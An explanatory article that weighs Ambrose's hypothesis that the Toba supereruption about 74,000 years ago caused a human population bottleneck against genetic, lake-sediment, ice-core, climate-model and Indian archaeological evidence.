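# The Toba eruption, the human bottleneck hypothesis and natural extinction risk in The Precipice

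## The eruption, Ambrose's hypothesis and the genetic evidence

About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra produced the largest known eruption of the Quaternary, the last 2.6 million years. *Homo sapiens* was living in Africa at the time, and perhaps in parts of Asia. In 1998 Stanley Ambrose, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that the cold after the eruption had cut humanity to a few thousand people. The idea spread well beyond anthropology, and Toba became a standard example of a natural event that nearly ended the human species. It therefore comes up in estimates of the risk of human extinction from natural causes, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020). Ambrose proposed the hypothesis to explain a pattern in human DNA, so it makes sense to test it first against the genetic evidence.

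### The size of the eruption

The eruption left a caldera, a basin that forms when the ground collapses into an emptied magma chamber. Lake Toba now fills most of it. The ash and rock form a deposit called the Youngest Toba Tuff (YTT), which geologists use as a time marker. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) gives its age as 73.7 ± 0.3 ka (thousand years ago). According to The Conversation's *Armageddon and its aftermath*, Michael Storey, Mokhtar Saidin and a colleague had earlier dated it to 73,880 years ago, with a 95% uncertainty of 640 years. The two dates agree within their errors.

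Volcanologists usually express the volume as dense rock equivalent, the space the material would fill without its pores and gaps. *The magnitude and impact of the Youngest Toba Tuff super-eruption*, which fits a computer model of ash dispersal to measured ash thicknesses, puts the ash at about 8,600 cubic kilometres as it fell, or 3,800 as dense rock. Adding the pyroclastic flows, the avalanches of hot gas and rock that buried northern Sumatra, brings the dense-rock total to about 5,300. Park and colleagues cite a range with that figure at the top, 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres. They place it three orders of magnitude above the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines.

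A recalculation by Christine Lane's group at Cambridge and colleagues in Italy and France puts the volume near the bottom of that range, at about 3,170 cubic kilometres. *Объем суперизвержения Тобы оценили в 3170 кубических километров* (Подрезов, 2026) reports the details on the Russian science site N + 1. The uncertainty remains wide. The estimate for the ash alone is about 1,204 cubic kilometres, with a 68% interval of 390 to 3,718. The group also puts the eruption's length at about 36 hours, down from 9 to 14 days in earlier estimates.

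On the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), the usual scale, each step at the upper end means ten times more erupted material. A supereruption scores 8, which means at least 1,000 cubic kilometres. The University of St Andrews' *New research precisely dates one of Earth's largest known super-eruptions* puts that at ten times the class of Tambora in 1815 and a hundred times the class of Pinatubo. Volcanologists also use a magnitude scale based on mass, defined as the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. The Conversation gives more than seven trillion tonnes (7 × 10¹⁵ kilograms) for Toba, which works out at a magnitude of about 8.8. The highest volume estimate would raise it to roughly 9.1.

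These figures don't establish how cold the world became, because sulphur causes the cooling, and estimates of how much Toba released differ by a factor of 90.

### Ambrose's argument

Ambrose built on the "Weak Garden of Eden" model, which Henry Harpending and colleagues had published in 1993. In this model, modern humans spread from one restricted region around 100 ka. The separated populations then went through bottlenecks, sharp falls in numbers that reduce genetic diversity. Around 50 ka they grew dramatically, first in Africa and later in Eurasia. The proposed cause of this growth was the spread of more efficient stone tools invented in equatorial Africa.

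Ambrose accepted the bottlenecks and the population growth and looked for a climatic cause. Michael Rampino and Stephen Self had already argued in 1992 that Toba caused a volcanic winter, years of cooling from sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. They estimated that the world cooled by 3 to 5°C for several years, and high latitudes by as much as 15°C. Ambrose put the length of the winter at six years. He described the thousand years that followed, about 71 to 70 ka on the ice-core chronology he used, as the coldest of the Late Pleistocene. He wrote that the eruption had apparently triggered this cold millennium too.

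Few people could have lived through such a period outside warm refuges in the tropics. The largest refuges lay in equatorial Africa, so most of the survivors should have been there. Numbers recovered either when the cold millennium ended or some 10,000 years later, when the glacial period known as marine isotope stage 4 gave way to the milder stage 3. (Geologists number the warm and cold periods of the past from oxygen isotopes in ocean sediments.)

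Ambrose used this to explain why Africans are genetically more diverse than everyone else. He suggested that their bottleneck had been less severe, whereas the usual explanation was that their populations had started growing earlier. He also suggested that if Toba scattered humanity into small, isolated groups, regional populations may have diverged abruptly, only 70,000 years ago. In such groups, chance shifts gene frequencies quickly, and the descendants carry only the gene variants that the few founders happened to have.

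The hedges in that account are Ambrose's own. He stated the size of the eruption and the cold millennium as facts. But he called the link between the two "apparent", wrote that the winter "could have" decimated most human populations, and made the claim about rapid divergence conditional, with an "if". He was firmer later. In his 2003 defence of the hypothesis, discussed below, he called living people the descendants of a few small groups of tropical Africans. The Peabody Museum's notice for a lecture he gave at Harvard, *Volcanic Winter, Population Bottlenecks, and Human Evolution* (2015), presents the decimation of both modern humans and Neanderthals as settled.

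Popular accounts dropped the hedges and gave a range of population figures. The University of Illinois' *Volcanic Change* (2005), from Ambrose's own university, gives "a few thousand" survivors in one paragraph and 25,000 in the next. IFLScience's *74,000 Years Ago Was A Terrible Time To Be A Human* gives 3,000 to 10,000, and traces the idea of a bottleneck to a 1972 finding that human haemoglobin varies surprisingly little. Mental Floss' *The Prehistoric Disaster That Almost Erased Humans From Earth* (2026) gives about one thousand reproductive adults, without qualification. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Largest Volcanic Eruption in Human History Changed the World* (2025) is an extract from a book called *When Humans Nearly Vanished*. The figures differ partly because some count survivors, some count breeding adults, and several are based on a technical quantity that is not a head count.

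### How much diversity a crash removes

That quantity is the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the observed rate. In the idealised population, people mate at random, numbers stay constant and everyone has the same chance of leaving children. Real populations don't meet these conditions, so N is usually far smaller than the number of people alive. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, notes that the two can differ by orders of magnitude. Geneticists put the human N at around 10,000 for much of our history, so an estimate of 10,000 is about normal for humans and doesn't mean that only 10,000 people were alive.

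The effect of a crash on diversity follows from a short calculation. Let diversity mean the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, differ. N people carry 2N copies. Two copies in the next generation descend from the same parental copy with probability 1/(2N), in which case they match (leaving new mutations aside). Each generation therefore costs a fraction 1/(2N) of the diversity, and after t generations the share that remains is

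(1 − 1/(2N))^t

With N = 1,000, one generation costs 0.05%. Five hundred generations cost about 22%. Other combinations give the following losses.

| Length of the low period | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 20 generations | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50 generations (about 1,000 years) | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.25% |
| 500 generations | 22% | 8% | 2.5% |

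A six-year volcanic winter lasts less than a third of a generation. Even if it had reduced the effective population size to ten, 95% of the diversity would have survived if numbers had recovered a generation later. A volcanic winter could therefore kill most of humanity and barely reduce this measure of diversity, unless the population then stayed small for a very long time.

In this formula, the loss of diversity depends almost entirely on the ratio of t to N, so diversity alone cannot distinguish a short, severe bottleneck caused by a catastrophe from a long, mild one. Twenty generations at an effective size of 40 would also remove about 22% of diversity.

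It also makes Toba a poor explanation for why humans are so genetically alike. Diversity builds up in rough proportion to long-term effective size. If N did stay at 1,000 for 500 generations, a population whose diversity now corresponds to an effective size of 10,000 would have had diversity corresponding to about 13,000 before the crash. Human diversity would therefore have been low even without the eruption.

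### The 2003 exchange

Five years after Ambrose's paper, the *Journal of Human Evolution* published a critique and his reply. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith first looked for damage to other species in *The super-eruption of Toba, did it cause a human bottleneck?* They reasoned that a volcanic winter severe enough to devastate a species as adaptable as humans should have harmed more specialised animals even more. They knew of no mammal extinction attributed to Toba, and an earlier test by Erwin and Vogel had found no link between supereruptions and mass extinctions.

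Their best evidence on the blast itself came from the Mentawai islands, about 350 kilometres from the volcano. Nine mammal species, including four primates, live only there, and all nine depend on rainforest. The islands have been separate from Sumatra for about three million years, so the forest must have survived throughout that time. They concluded that heavy ash probably did not destroy life at that distance.

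In *Did the super-eruption of Toba cause a human population bottleneck?*, Ambrose answered that the islands lay upwind, where one would expect little damage. He also pointed out that he had never claimed any extinctions, and that an eruption of similar size in the Ordovician, more than 440 million years ago, had apparently caused none. A bottleneck in another species would show up only in a large sample of its gene sequences. At the time, the chimpanzee was the only other species with such data, and the eastern subspecies did show population growth at about 67 ka. These replies explain why the absence of extinctions does not refute the hypothesis, but one chimpanzee subspecies is weak evidence for it.

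Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith accepted that geneticists had found a human bottleneck, but argued that neither its shape nor its date tied it to Toba. If the eruption had caused it, a large population should have shrunk suddenly and then recovered. The studies they cited pointed instead to a population that stayed small for a long period, then grew somewhere between 100 and 50 ka. They added that a window of 50,000 years was too wide to attribute anything to one eruption.

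Ambrose replied that virtually every genetic study of past population size had identified a significant late Pleistocene bottleneck. He denied having proposed a narrow hourglass. His bottleneck had three successive causes: the six-year winter, the cold millennium, and stage 4 of the glacial record, from 68 to 59.5 ka. Together they covered 11,500 years, or 550 generations. He conceded that the winter alone might have caused a dramatic crash but "could not itself have greatly affected the genetic structure" of humanity, because Alan Rogers and Lynn Jorde had shown in 1995 that a bottleneck of a single generation leaves no significant genetic imprint.

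This concession leaves the volcano a much smaller role. At N = 1,000, Ambrose's full 550 generations remove about 24% of diversity, of which the winter and the cold millennium together account for about 2.5 percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the loss occurs in stage 4, a glacial period in the regular cycle of ice ages that would very likely have come without Toba. So even on Ambrose's timetable, the genetic signal would mostly reflect a long cold period. Toba's share depends on whether the eruption set off the cold millennium or hastened the glaciation, and the evidence on that comes from ice cores and lake mud rather than genes.

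His case for the date was also fragile, because it depended on the estimated date of "African Eve", the woman from whom all living people inherit their mitochondrial DNA. Ambrose used a rule of thumb from Harpending's group that population growth began about halfway between Eve and the present. If Eve lived at 135 ka, growth began at about 67 ka, shortly after Toba. But Marta Lahr and Robert Foley had used a date of about 240 ka for Eve, and blamed the previous glacial period, from 190 to 130 ka, for the bottleneck. Halving their date puts the start of growth at about 120 ka, so one revision of the molecular clock shifts the event by about 50,000 years.

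### Why growth does not date a crash

A more basic problem is that most of the studies in Ambrose's list detected population growth. Hawks says many geneticists, himself included, raised this early on. When a population expands, many family lines survive that would otherwise have died out, and they branch from one another at about the same time. Geneticists see this as a star-shaped tree, or as a bulge in the distribution of genetic differences between pairs of people. They use the size of those differences to date the expansion.

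Evidence that a population grew does not date any earlier fall. A population that grew at 60 ka may have crashed at 74 ka or at 130 ka, or may have been small for as far back as anyone can trace it. Hawks describes the match between the growth dates and the eruption as a small overlap between enormous confidence limits. He adds that even the mitochondrial data of the 1990s ruled out a single short bottleneck after Toba as the explanation for African variation. Hawks has a stake here because he led a 2000 paper that put the human bottleneck about two million years ago, a claim Ambrose dismissed as unrealistic. The point about growth and contraction does not depend on who was right in that dispute.

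### What whole genomes added

In 2011 Heng Li and Richard Durbin showed how to estimate the size of past populations directly from a single person's genome. Everyone carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and recombination has cut these into many stretches with separate histories. The more the two copies of a stretch differ, the longer ago their common ancestor lived. Traced back in time, two lines of descent meet sooner in a small population, so a period with unusually many common ancestors was probably one of low effective population size.

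Chad Yost and colleagues, whose review of the evidence Hawks quotes at length, describe the curves from this method as showing a population that was always fairly low, began to fall around 150 ka and kept falling until about 30 ka. The Toba eruption came partway through this decline, and the curves do not show a healthy population collapsing at 74 ka. Yost and colleagues accept that the population may really have shrunk between about 150 and 130 ka, during the previous glacial period, but warn that the peak before it could be an artefact. If Africans then lived in separate groups that later mixed, the method would overestimate the population at that time, and the apparent decline afterwards would partly reflect the mixing.

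The sharpest bottleneck appears only in the ancestors of people outside Africa. Estimates of its date have converged on about 50,000 years ago. Yost and colleagues attribute it to a founder effect, in which a small group left Africa carrying only part of the continent's genetic diversity. Diversity also declines steadily with distance from Africa, as expected if a subset of each region's population settled the next. Yost and colleagues argue that a severe crash in the source population should have made this pattern less regular.

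This alone does not refute Ambrose's hypothesis, because he had made the same distinction. In his 2003 reply, he attributed two later bottlenecks to small groups leaving Africa and used Toba to explain only an earlier one within Africa. His hypothesis therefore has to be tested against African genomes, which give a less clear result than the popular rebuttals suggest. The effective size of African populations did dip, but less than outside Africa, and it stayed around 10,000. In genomes from the Luhya and Maasai of East Africa, the low point falls at 70 to 80 ka, which includes the date of the eruption. In genomes from the Yoruba of West Africa, it falls at about 50 ka. Geneticists disagree about the cause of the dip, and a worsening climate is one candidate.

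The match in East Africa is still weak evidence for Toba. The decline that ends in that low point began well over 100,000 years earlier, and a worldwide crash should also have appeared in the Yoruba curve at the same date. However, the method smooths abrupt changes and can spread a sudden fall over tens of thousands of years, so a gradual curve does not prove a gradual decline. The curves do exclude, with fair confidence, a crash in Africa to an effective size of about a thousand that lasted for hundreds of generations.

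In 2023, geneticists inferred a much older bottleneck, in which human ancestors dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930 and 813 ka. Other researchers have disputed the result, and the event, if it happened, is unrelated to Toba, which erupted more than 700,000 years later.

The genetic evidence does not rule out a brief disaster with a quick recovery, since such an event would leave almost no genetic trace. Hawks calls the near-extinction story a myth, but grants that it is very hard to disprove that the eruption had some effect on people alive at the time.

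## What lake mud, ice cores and climate models show

Climate records test Ambrose's account more directly than genetic data do, because they can show how cold the world became after the eruption and for how long. They can test both the six-year volcanic winter and the cold millennium that followed it in his account.

### How an eruption cools the planet

The sulphur that causes the cooling comes out as sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, usually called sulphate. Sulphate washes out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, for months to years, according to Crick, Burke and colleagues (*New insights into the ∼74 ka Toba eruption from sulfur isotopes*, 2021). Toba's plume easily reached the stratosphere. *Understanding the plume dynamics of explosive super-eruptions* estimates that plumes from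 eruptions of its intensity rise 60 to 70 kilometres, with most of the material spreading out between 20 and 50 kilometres.

The haze's effect on temperature also depends on the size of its droplets. A given mass of sulphate has more surface area if the droplets are small, so the haze blocks sunlight roughly in proportion to its mass divided by the droplets' radius. It also traps heat rising from the ground, as a greenhouse gas does, but this effect depends much less on droplet size. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) puts the break-even radius at about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), above which the haze warms the surface.

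More sulphur makes bigger droplets, because they collide and merge and because new sulphate condenses on the old. How much bigger is uncertain, since no one has measured the haze from an eruption with more sulphur than Pinatubo's in 1991. Pinatubo put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and its droplets reached a radius of about 0.55 micrometres. Researchers usually scale up from there with a power law:

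R = 0.55 × (M / 18)^k

R is the radius in micrometres, M is the mass of sulphur dioxide in millions of tonnes, and k lies between 0 and 1/3. If k = 0, extra sulphur only makes more droplets of the same size. If k = 1/3, all the extra sulphur goes into the same number of droplets, whose volume grows in proportion to the mass. McGraw and colleagues ran a climate model across this range. The results below are for 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a common choice in simulations of Toba.

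| k | Droplet radius (micrometres) | Thickness of the haze to sunlight (Pinatubo = 1) | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 111 | about 11°C of cooling |
| 1/5 | 1.4 | 43 | strong cooling |
| 1/4 | 1.8 | 34 | moderate cooling |
| 1/3 | 2.6 | 23 | warming, by up to about 2°C |

The same mass of gas can therefore produce a catastrophe or a slight warming, depending on a quantity that left no physical trace.

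### How much sulphur Toba released

The mass is uncertain as well. Park and colleagues give a range of 100 to 9,000 million tonnes of sulphur for the amount that reached the stratosphere. (Modellers often count sulphur dioxide instead, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it.)

Researchers can estimate the sulphur release from melt inclusions, small pockets of magma that crystals trapped before the eruption. Chesner and Luhr used them in 2010 to estimate 33 million tonnes, which is below even Park's range and only slightly more than Tambora released in 1815. Costa's group used the same measurements with different assumptions and a different eruption volume, and got 850 to 1,750 million tonnes. The estimates are uncertain partly because sulphur can collect in a separate fluid in the magma chamber. Black, Lamarque and colleagues explain in *Global climate disruption and regional climate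 shelters after the Toba supereruption* that the amount in the fluid depends on how oxidised the magma was, and that the measurements for Toba allow for a tenfold difference. Melt inclusions also cannot show how much of the sulphur reached the stratosphere.

Polar ice provides a more direct measure, because sulphate from large tropical eruptions settles on both Greenland and Antarctica. Toba released around 200 million tonnes of sulphur, according to current ice-core estimates. This is about 22 times as much as Pinatubo, although Toba ejected about a thousand times as much rock as Pinatubo did. It is only about three times as much as Samalas, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1257.

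The ice-core figure assumes that researchers have picked the right layer of ice, which they may not have. A wrong choice would probably not change the figure tenfold, since the estimates that Black and colleagues cite for several candidate layers run from about 75 to 175 million tonnes. McGraw's group raises a more serious worry, that very large droplets may fall out of the air before they reach the poles, in which case estimates from the ice would be too low.

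### Lake Malawi

Lake mud can show how the climate changed after an eruption if researchers can find the layer from that time. In 2013 Lane, Chorn and Johnson reported in *Ash from the Toba supereruption in Lake Malawi shows no volcanic winter* that they had found this layer about 7,000 kilometres from the volcano. It contained cryptotephra, volcanic glass shards too small and sparse to see, whose chemistry matched the Youngest Toba Tuff. The sediment around it showed no significant change in climate. The group also estimated a cooling of 1.5°C from chemical traces of microbes that adapt their structure to the climate, according to Physics Today's *Supervolcano may not have been as devastating as thought* (2013). Lane concluded in the University of Oxford's *Doubt over 'volcanic winter' after Toba super-eruption* that the eruption "did not significantly alter the climate of East Africa".

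Roberts, Storey and Haslam responded to the paper in a published comment, *Toba supereruption* (2013). They accepted that the eruption had limited impact on ecosystems around the lake. They also discussed the eruption's age, which Lane's group had given as 75,000 years, about a thousand years more than Storey's own dating. They described the evidence as covering changes over decades to millennia. This limits its use here, because a winter of a few years can disappear in a record that averages over decades.

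In a later study of the same lake, Lily Jackson and colleagues examined the remains of organisms that had lived there and also found no sign of a widespread volcanic winter, according to *Lake sediments suggest mild volcanic winter after massive Toba eruption* (Oleson, 2015). For *Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi, East Africa* (2018), Yost, Jackson and colleagues counted charcoal and phytoliths, which are microscopic plant remains, in samples that each covered less than ten years. If the cold had killed much of the vegetation, wildfires should have followed and more charcoal should have washed into the lake. The charcoal stayed within its normal range, according to *No volcanic winter in East Africa from ancient Toba eruption* (2018). In that article, Yost says he hopes the result will be the "final nail in the coffin" of the catastrophe hypothesis.

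The later Lake Malawi studies used a cooling of about 4°C as their benchmark, roughly the most that earlier climate models had produced for Africa. The lake's sediment makes a drop of that size very unlikely, but a cooling of about a degree that lasted a year or two could still have gone undetected.

### Lake Chala

Researchers could look for such a short event only in mud that preserves individual years. Lake Chala, a small crater lake near Kilimanjaro on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, has such mud. The lake is about 90 metres deep, and its bottom water is still and contains no oxygen, so the layers of mud stay as they settled.

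One dark layer and one pale layer form on the lake bed each year. From October to May, a period with two rainy seasons and a short, warm dry season between them, warm water floats on top of cold and the lake hardly mixes. Algae and washed-in soil build up in a dark layer. In the dry season from June to September, cooler air and monsoon winds stir the upper water and bring up nutrients. Diatoms, algae with shells of silica, then bloom, and their shells form the pale layer. A thick pale layer therefore indicates that this dry season was long or cool. The layers are sensitive to temperature, since even the mild swings between El Niño and La Niña years have changed their thickness over the past century.

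In a study published in July 2026, Park and colleagues examined about 450 years of this mud on either side of the Toba ash. The ash forms a sharp-edged layer 0.3 millimetres thick. It lies near the top of a dark layer, so it must have fallen in the second half of the October-to-May period. A few diatoms lie in the thin organic films within and on top of the ash, which suggests the slight mixing typical of January and February. Toba therefore erupted in the northern winter, whereas an earlier study of the ash's distribution had favoured summer. The season matters because a winter eruption sends more sulphate into the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the land is.

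Park's group interprets the organic films as a substance that diatoms secrete under acute stress, perhaps during a month or two of dim light, and found no other clear examples in the dark mud below. The first dry season after the eruption then left a pale layer 1.2 millimetres thick, although the lake had formed hardly any pale layers in the previous 260 years or so. The next dark layer is faint and only about 0.1 millimetres thick, so the rains were poor and little soil washed in. The second year's pale layer was thinner and its dark layer more distinct. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought and cooling probably lasted no more than about 18 months.

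A few decades before Toba erupted, a volcano in East Africa dropped far more glass into the lake than Toba later did, and no strong diatom bloom followed. This suggests that Toba's ash did not simply fertilise the diatoms.

The estimate of the cooling is less direct. If the region had cooled by more than about 2°C, as it did in the last ice age, the lake would have mixed to the bottom and produced bands of mud centimetres thick. The mud from the cooler decades after Toba still has fine annual layers, so even that longer cooling stayed below 2°C. Two chemical ratios, one reflecting the abundance of diatoms and the other the depth of mixing, jumped after the eruption by about a quarter of their total range in the record. Assuming that the ratios rise roughly in proportion to the cooling, Park and colleagues argue that the eruption cooled the area by no more than 1°C. Their best estimate of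 the maximum is around 0.5°C.

The assumption is open to question because wind and rainfall also affect the ratios. But a simpler comparison that doesn't rely on this assumption supports the same conclusion. The thick pale layer that formed after Toba is not unusual compared with those from the following decades, when there was no comparable eruption to explain them.

### Ice cores and the cold millennium

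An 18-month disturbance in East Africa does not show whether Toba set off the much longer cooling in the north. Ambrose's cold millennium corresponds to Greenland Stadial 20, one of many cold phases in the Greenland ice-core record. The sulphate layers most likely to be from Toba lie partway through the shift into this stadial, so the cooling had already begun. Crick and colleagues infer that Toba did not trigger the cooling, though they cannot rule out that the eruption strengthened it.

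Around the time of the Toba eruption, the Northern Hemisphere cooled while the Southern Hemisphere warmed, a pattern that recurs throughout the ice age. Anders Svensson, who led the work that matched the Greenland and Antarctic ice cores from this period, told ScienceNordic that the cores show "no general global cooling as a result of the eruption".

The eruption and the longer cooling are easier to tell apart in a core from the Arabian Sea. In *Coccolithophore assemblage composition during the Greenland Interstadial–Stadial 20 transition* (2024), Guballa, Bollmann and colleagues counted the chalky plates of coccolithophores, a kind of plankton. About two years after the eruption, the share of the small species typical of cold phases had risen from 5% to 47%. The community stayed disturbed for 8 to 19 years, then returned to its warm-phase composition. The lasting change to cold-phase plankton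 came only 100 to 130 years after the eruption. That recovery would be hard to explain if Toba had triggered the cold phase.

In *Bipolar ice-core records constrain possible dates and global radiative forcing*, Lin, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make the best remaining argument for a longer effect. In their Greenland records, the cooling speeds up after the layer they assign to Toba, and they suggest that the eruption may have amplified it. This is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than Ambrose's, and it depends on their having identified the right layer.

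No one has confirmed a Toba layer in polar ice. Volcanic glass from the eruption would settle the matter, but researchers have found none there, as Caron, Del Manzo and colleagues note in *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023). Svensson's team had listed nine sulphate peaks that appear at both poles within the uncertainty of the eruption's date. Crick and colleagues narrowed the list with sulphur isotopes. Ultraviolet light at or above the ozone layer alters the proportions of these isotopes in a way that most other processes do not, so the altered sulphate must have come from a very high plume. The strongest such signal yet reported in volcanic sulphate from polar ice is in a peak at 73.67 ka.

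Park's group uses a different peak, T2, which is about 70 years older. T2 is the largest sulphate peak in roughly 75,000 years in one Antarctic core, but in another it is only about a ninth as large, probably because so little snow falls there that the sulphate was poorly preserved. Because the transition took decades to centuries, the choice of peak affects how much of the cooling came before the eruption. The winter date and the 18-month limit from Lake Chala don't depend on this choice, because the glass is in the mud itself.

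Caron and colleagues argue more radically, from a marine core near Sumatra, that Toba's main phase consisted of about six eruptions over some 10,000 years. But the dates in such a core can be wrong by several thousand years, so it is poor evidence for what happened within a century or two of 74 ka.

### Why the climate models disagree

The most alarming figures for Toba come from climate models. In 2009 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a global cooling of more than 8°C, but their model did not calculate the growth of sulfate droplets. Even in that simulation, the effects ended within a few decades, far short of a millennium. A year later Claudia Timmreck and colleagues included droplet growth and found a peak cooling of about 3.5°C, with summers up to 12°C colder in the interior of the northern continents.

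Black and colleagues ran 42 simulations in 2021, varying the season, the height of the sulphur and the initial state of the climate. With 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, global cooling peaked at 2.3°C. With ten times as much, which they chose as a deliberate extreme, it peaked at 4.1°C, and about 1°C of cooling remained after ten years. The ice-core estimate is equivalent to about 400 million tonnes, much closer to the smaller case.

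The cooling was very uneven. In the extreme case, average annual temperatures fell by 8 to 10°C in parts of Europe, Asia and North America, yet almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and India had less than a 5% chance of cooling by more than 4°C. These regions may have served as climate shelters. The oceans moderate temperatures in the Southern Hemisphere, and in most of the simulations more of the haze lay over the north. Rainfall in India could still have dropped severely, although McGraw and Polvani (2025) argue from their own simulations that large eruptions have only modest effects on rainfall nearly everywhere.

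McGraw and colleagues trace most of the wide disagreement among the global figures to droplet size. In earlier simulations that assumed Toba released 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the peak droplet radius ranged from 0.75 to 1.87 micrometres. When McGraw's group took the mass and radius from each of several earlier studies and looked up the matching temperature in their own model, they closely reproduced the published results, but they could not do so with the mass alone.

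They then used Samalas to narrow the range. Tree rings suggest that northern lands cooled by only about 1°C in the coldest summer after the 1257 eruption. Small droplets would have caused more cooling, but droplets with a radius of about 0.86 to 1.22 micrometres fit the record. They extended a curve through Pinatubo and Samalas to larger eruptions. In their best estimate, cooling never exceeds 1°C, and extra sulphur eventually reduces it. They conclude that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C, however much sulphur an eruption releases, although it reaches about 5°C on the most pessimistic curve that still fits both eruptions.

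This is a long extrapolation from two data points, since 2,000 million tonnes is some 17 times what Samalas released. The model also did not account for larger droplets falling faster, so the warming at the far end of the curve may be physically unrealistic. The method looks better for Toba itself. If the ice core estimates are right, Toba released only about three times as much sulphur as Samalas, which requires much less extrapolation.

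Black's group showed that even their extreme case was compatible with African cooling of less than 4°C, the limit set by the Malawi studies. Park's 1°C limit from Lake Chala is a much stricter test for all the models, and a simulation that met the Malawi limit may well fail it.

Simulations differ on whether a mild East Africa implies a mild world. In Black's, Africa could stay mild while the north froze. In most of McGraw's, the Lake Malawi site cooled at least as much as the global average, so a mild record there would suggest a mild world. Ambrose's hypothesis depends mainly on conditions in Africa, where he placed most of the survivors, and the evidence there against a long volcanic winter is now strong. High latitudes have no comparable record. The known deposits of Toba ash are in Africa, southern and southeastern Asia and the surrounding seas, but not in Europe or Siberia, where Neanderthals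 and Denisovans lived and where Black's simulations put some of the worst cold.

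## What archaeological sites show about people who lived through it

Archaeologists can look for survivors directly by finding Toba ash in a dated sequence of sediment and comparing the tools, bones and hearths below it with those above. They need the ash because layers that fell straight from the plume mark the eruption itself, while other dating methods are too imprecise. Sites of this age are too old for radiocarbon dating, so researchers mostly use luminescence, which measures how long ago grains of quartz or feldspar were last exposed to sunlight. At 74,000 years, the error is typically 3,000 to 7,000 years either way, so a layer with that date could have formed thousands of years before or after the eruption.

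### Two river valleys in India

At Jwalapuram, a village in the Jurreru River valley of southern India, the Youngest Toba Tuff is so thick that local people quarry it. *Middle Paleolithic assemblages from the Indian subcontinent* (Petraglia, Korisettar and colleagues, 2007) reported similar stone tools below and above the ash and argued that humans of some kind had persisted in the region. *The 74 ka Toba super-eruption and southern Indian hominins* (Haslam, Clarkson and colleagues, 2010) described larger excavations at one of the quarries, Locality 3. Ambrose was a co-author of the 2010 paper.

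The ash at Locality 3 is up to 2.4 metres thick, but only about the lowest 4 centimetres fell there directly. Wind and water carried in the rest from the surrounding land, forming six beds, each topped by a dried, cracked crust. The beds may represent six yearly monsoon cycles. Carbon isotopes in lumps of soil carbonate show that the valley was already drying before the eruption. Grasses spread while the ash was building up, and grassy woodland later returned.

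The excavators found 337 artefacts below the ash and 174 above it. Both sets belong to the Middle Palaeolithic, a tradition of flake tools that archaeologists call the Middle Stone Age in sub-Saharan Africa. Complete limestone flakes from the two levels did not differ significantly on any of 20 measurements. After the eruption, however, toolmakers prepared their cores (the blocks from which they struck flakes) less carefully and more often worked them from several sides. Haslam and colleagues interpret this as gradual change within one tradition. They conclude that the later toolmakers were locals and that Toba probably did not wipe out India's human population.

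The evidence from Locality 3 does not show that anyone was living there when the ash fell. The lower tools lie about 1.2 metres beneath the ash, under clay that contains none, and the upper tools begin only partway through the soil above it. The luminescence dates, 77 ± 6 ka below the ash and 74 ± 7 ka above, can't establish how long the spot was empty. Elsewhere in the valley, the ash directly covers a surface that people had used, so people were in the valley shortly before the eruption. Haslam and colleagues suggest that they then moved to springs on the nearby plateaus, where the ash would soon have washed or blown away.

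It is also unclear who these people were, because no one has found human fossils of this age in India. To identify them, the team compared 827 stone cores from 30 sites in Africa, Europe and Asia. The Jwalapuram cores grouped with those from sub-Saharan Africa, which made *Homo sapiens* the most likely maker. But only 30 of the cores came from the valley's Middle Palaeolithic levels, and the analysis assigned individual cores to the correct regional group only 41% of the time. Other human species may have made similar tools. *Deep-rooted Indian Middle Palaeolithic* dates the start of this tradition in South Asia to between about 390 and 150 ka, possibly well before our species arrived. A genetic study, *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, raises the possibility that Neanderthals and Denisovans lived there too.

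Even if *Homo sapiens* made all the tools, the people who made those above the ash may not have descended from the people who made those below it. A group that moved into an empty valley could have made tools in much the same way. The resemblance to African tools strengthens this objection, since newcomers from Africa might have brought the same techniques. Haslam and colleagues assume that colonists would have carried new technologies, but whether they did would depend on where they came from and when.

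Dhaba, in the Son River valley of northern India, has a longer sequence. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues found a tool industry there that hardly changed between about 80,000 and 65,000 years ago (*Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, 2020). Levallois pieces, made by shaping a core so that a flake of a planned form can be struck from it, make up 2.9% of the artefacts in the older deposit and 3.0% in the younger. Very small blades do not appear until about 48,000 years ago.

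The dates are too imprecise to rule out that people left for a thousand years or more around the time of the eruption. The older deposit gave ages of 79,600 and 78,000 years and the younger one 70,600 and 65,200 years, with errors of 3,000 to 4,000 years. The number of artefacts falls from 719 to 132, but this is weak evidence about population, because the number also depends on how much sediment the team dug and how long each deposit took to form.

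The evidence for Toba ash is also much weaker at Dhaba than at Jwalapuram. The team found only six glass shards and could not rule out contamination, since some of the same researchers had visited nearby sites with thick Toba deposits. Without the shards, the comparison relies on luminescence dating alone. Clarkson and colleagues acknowledge that populations in the region may have shrunk or replaced one another.

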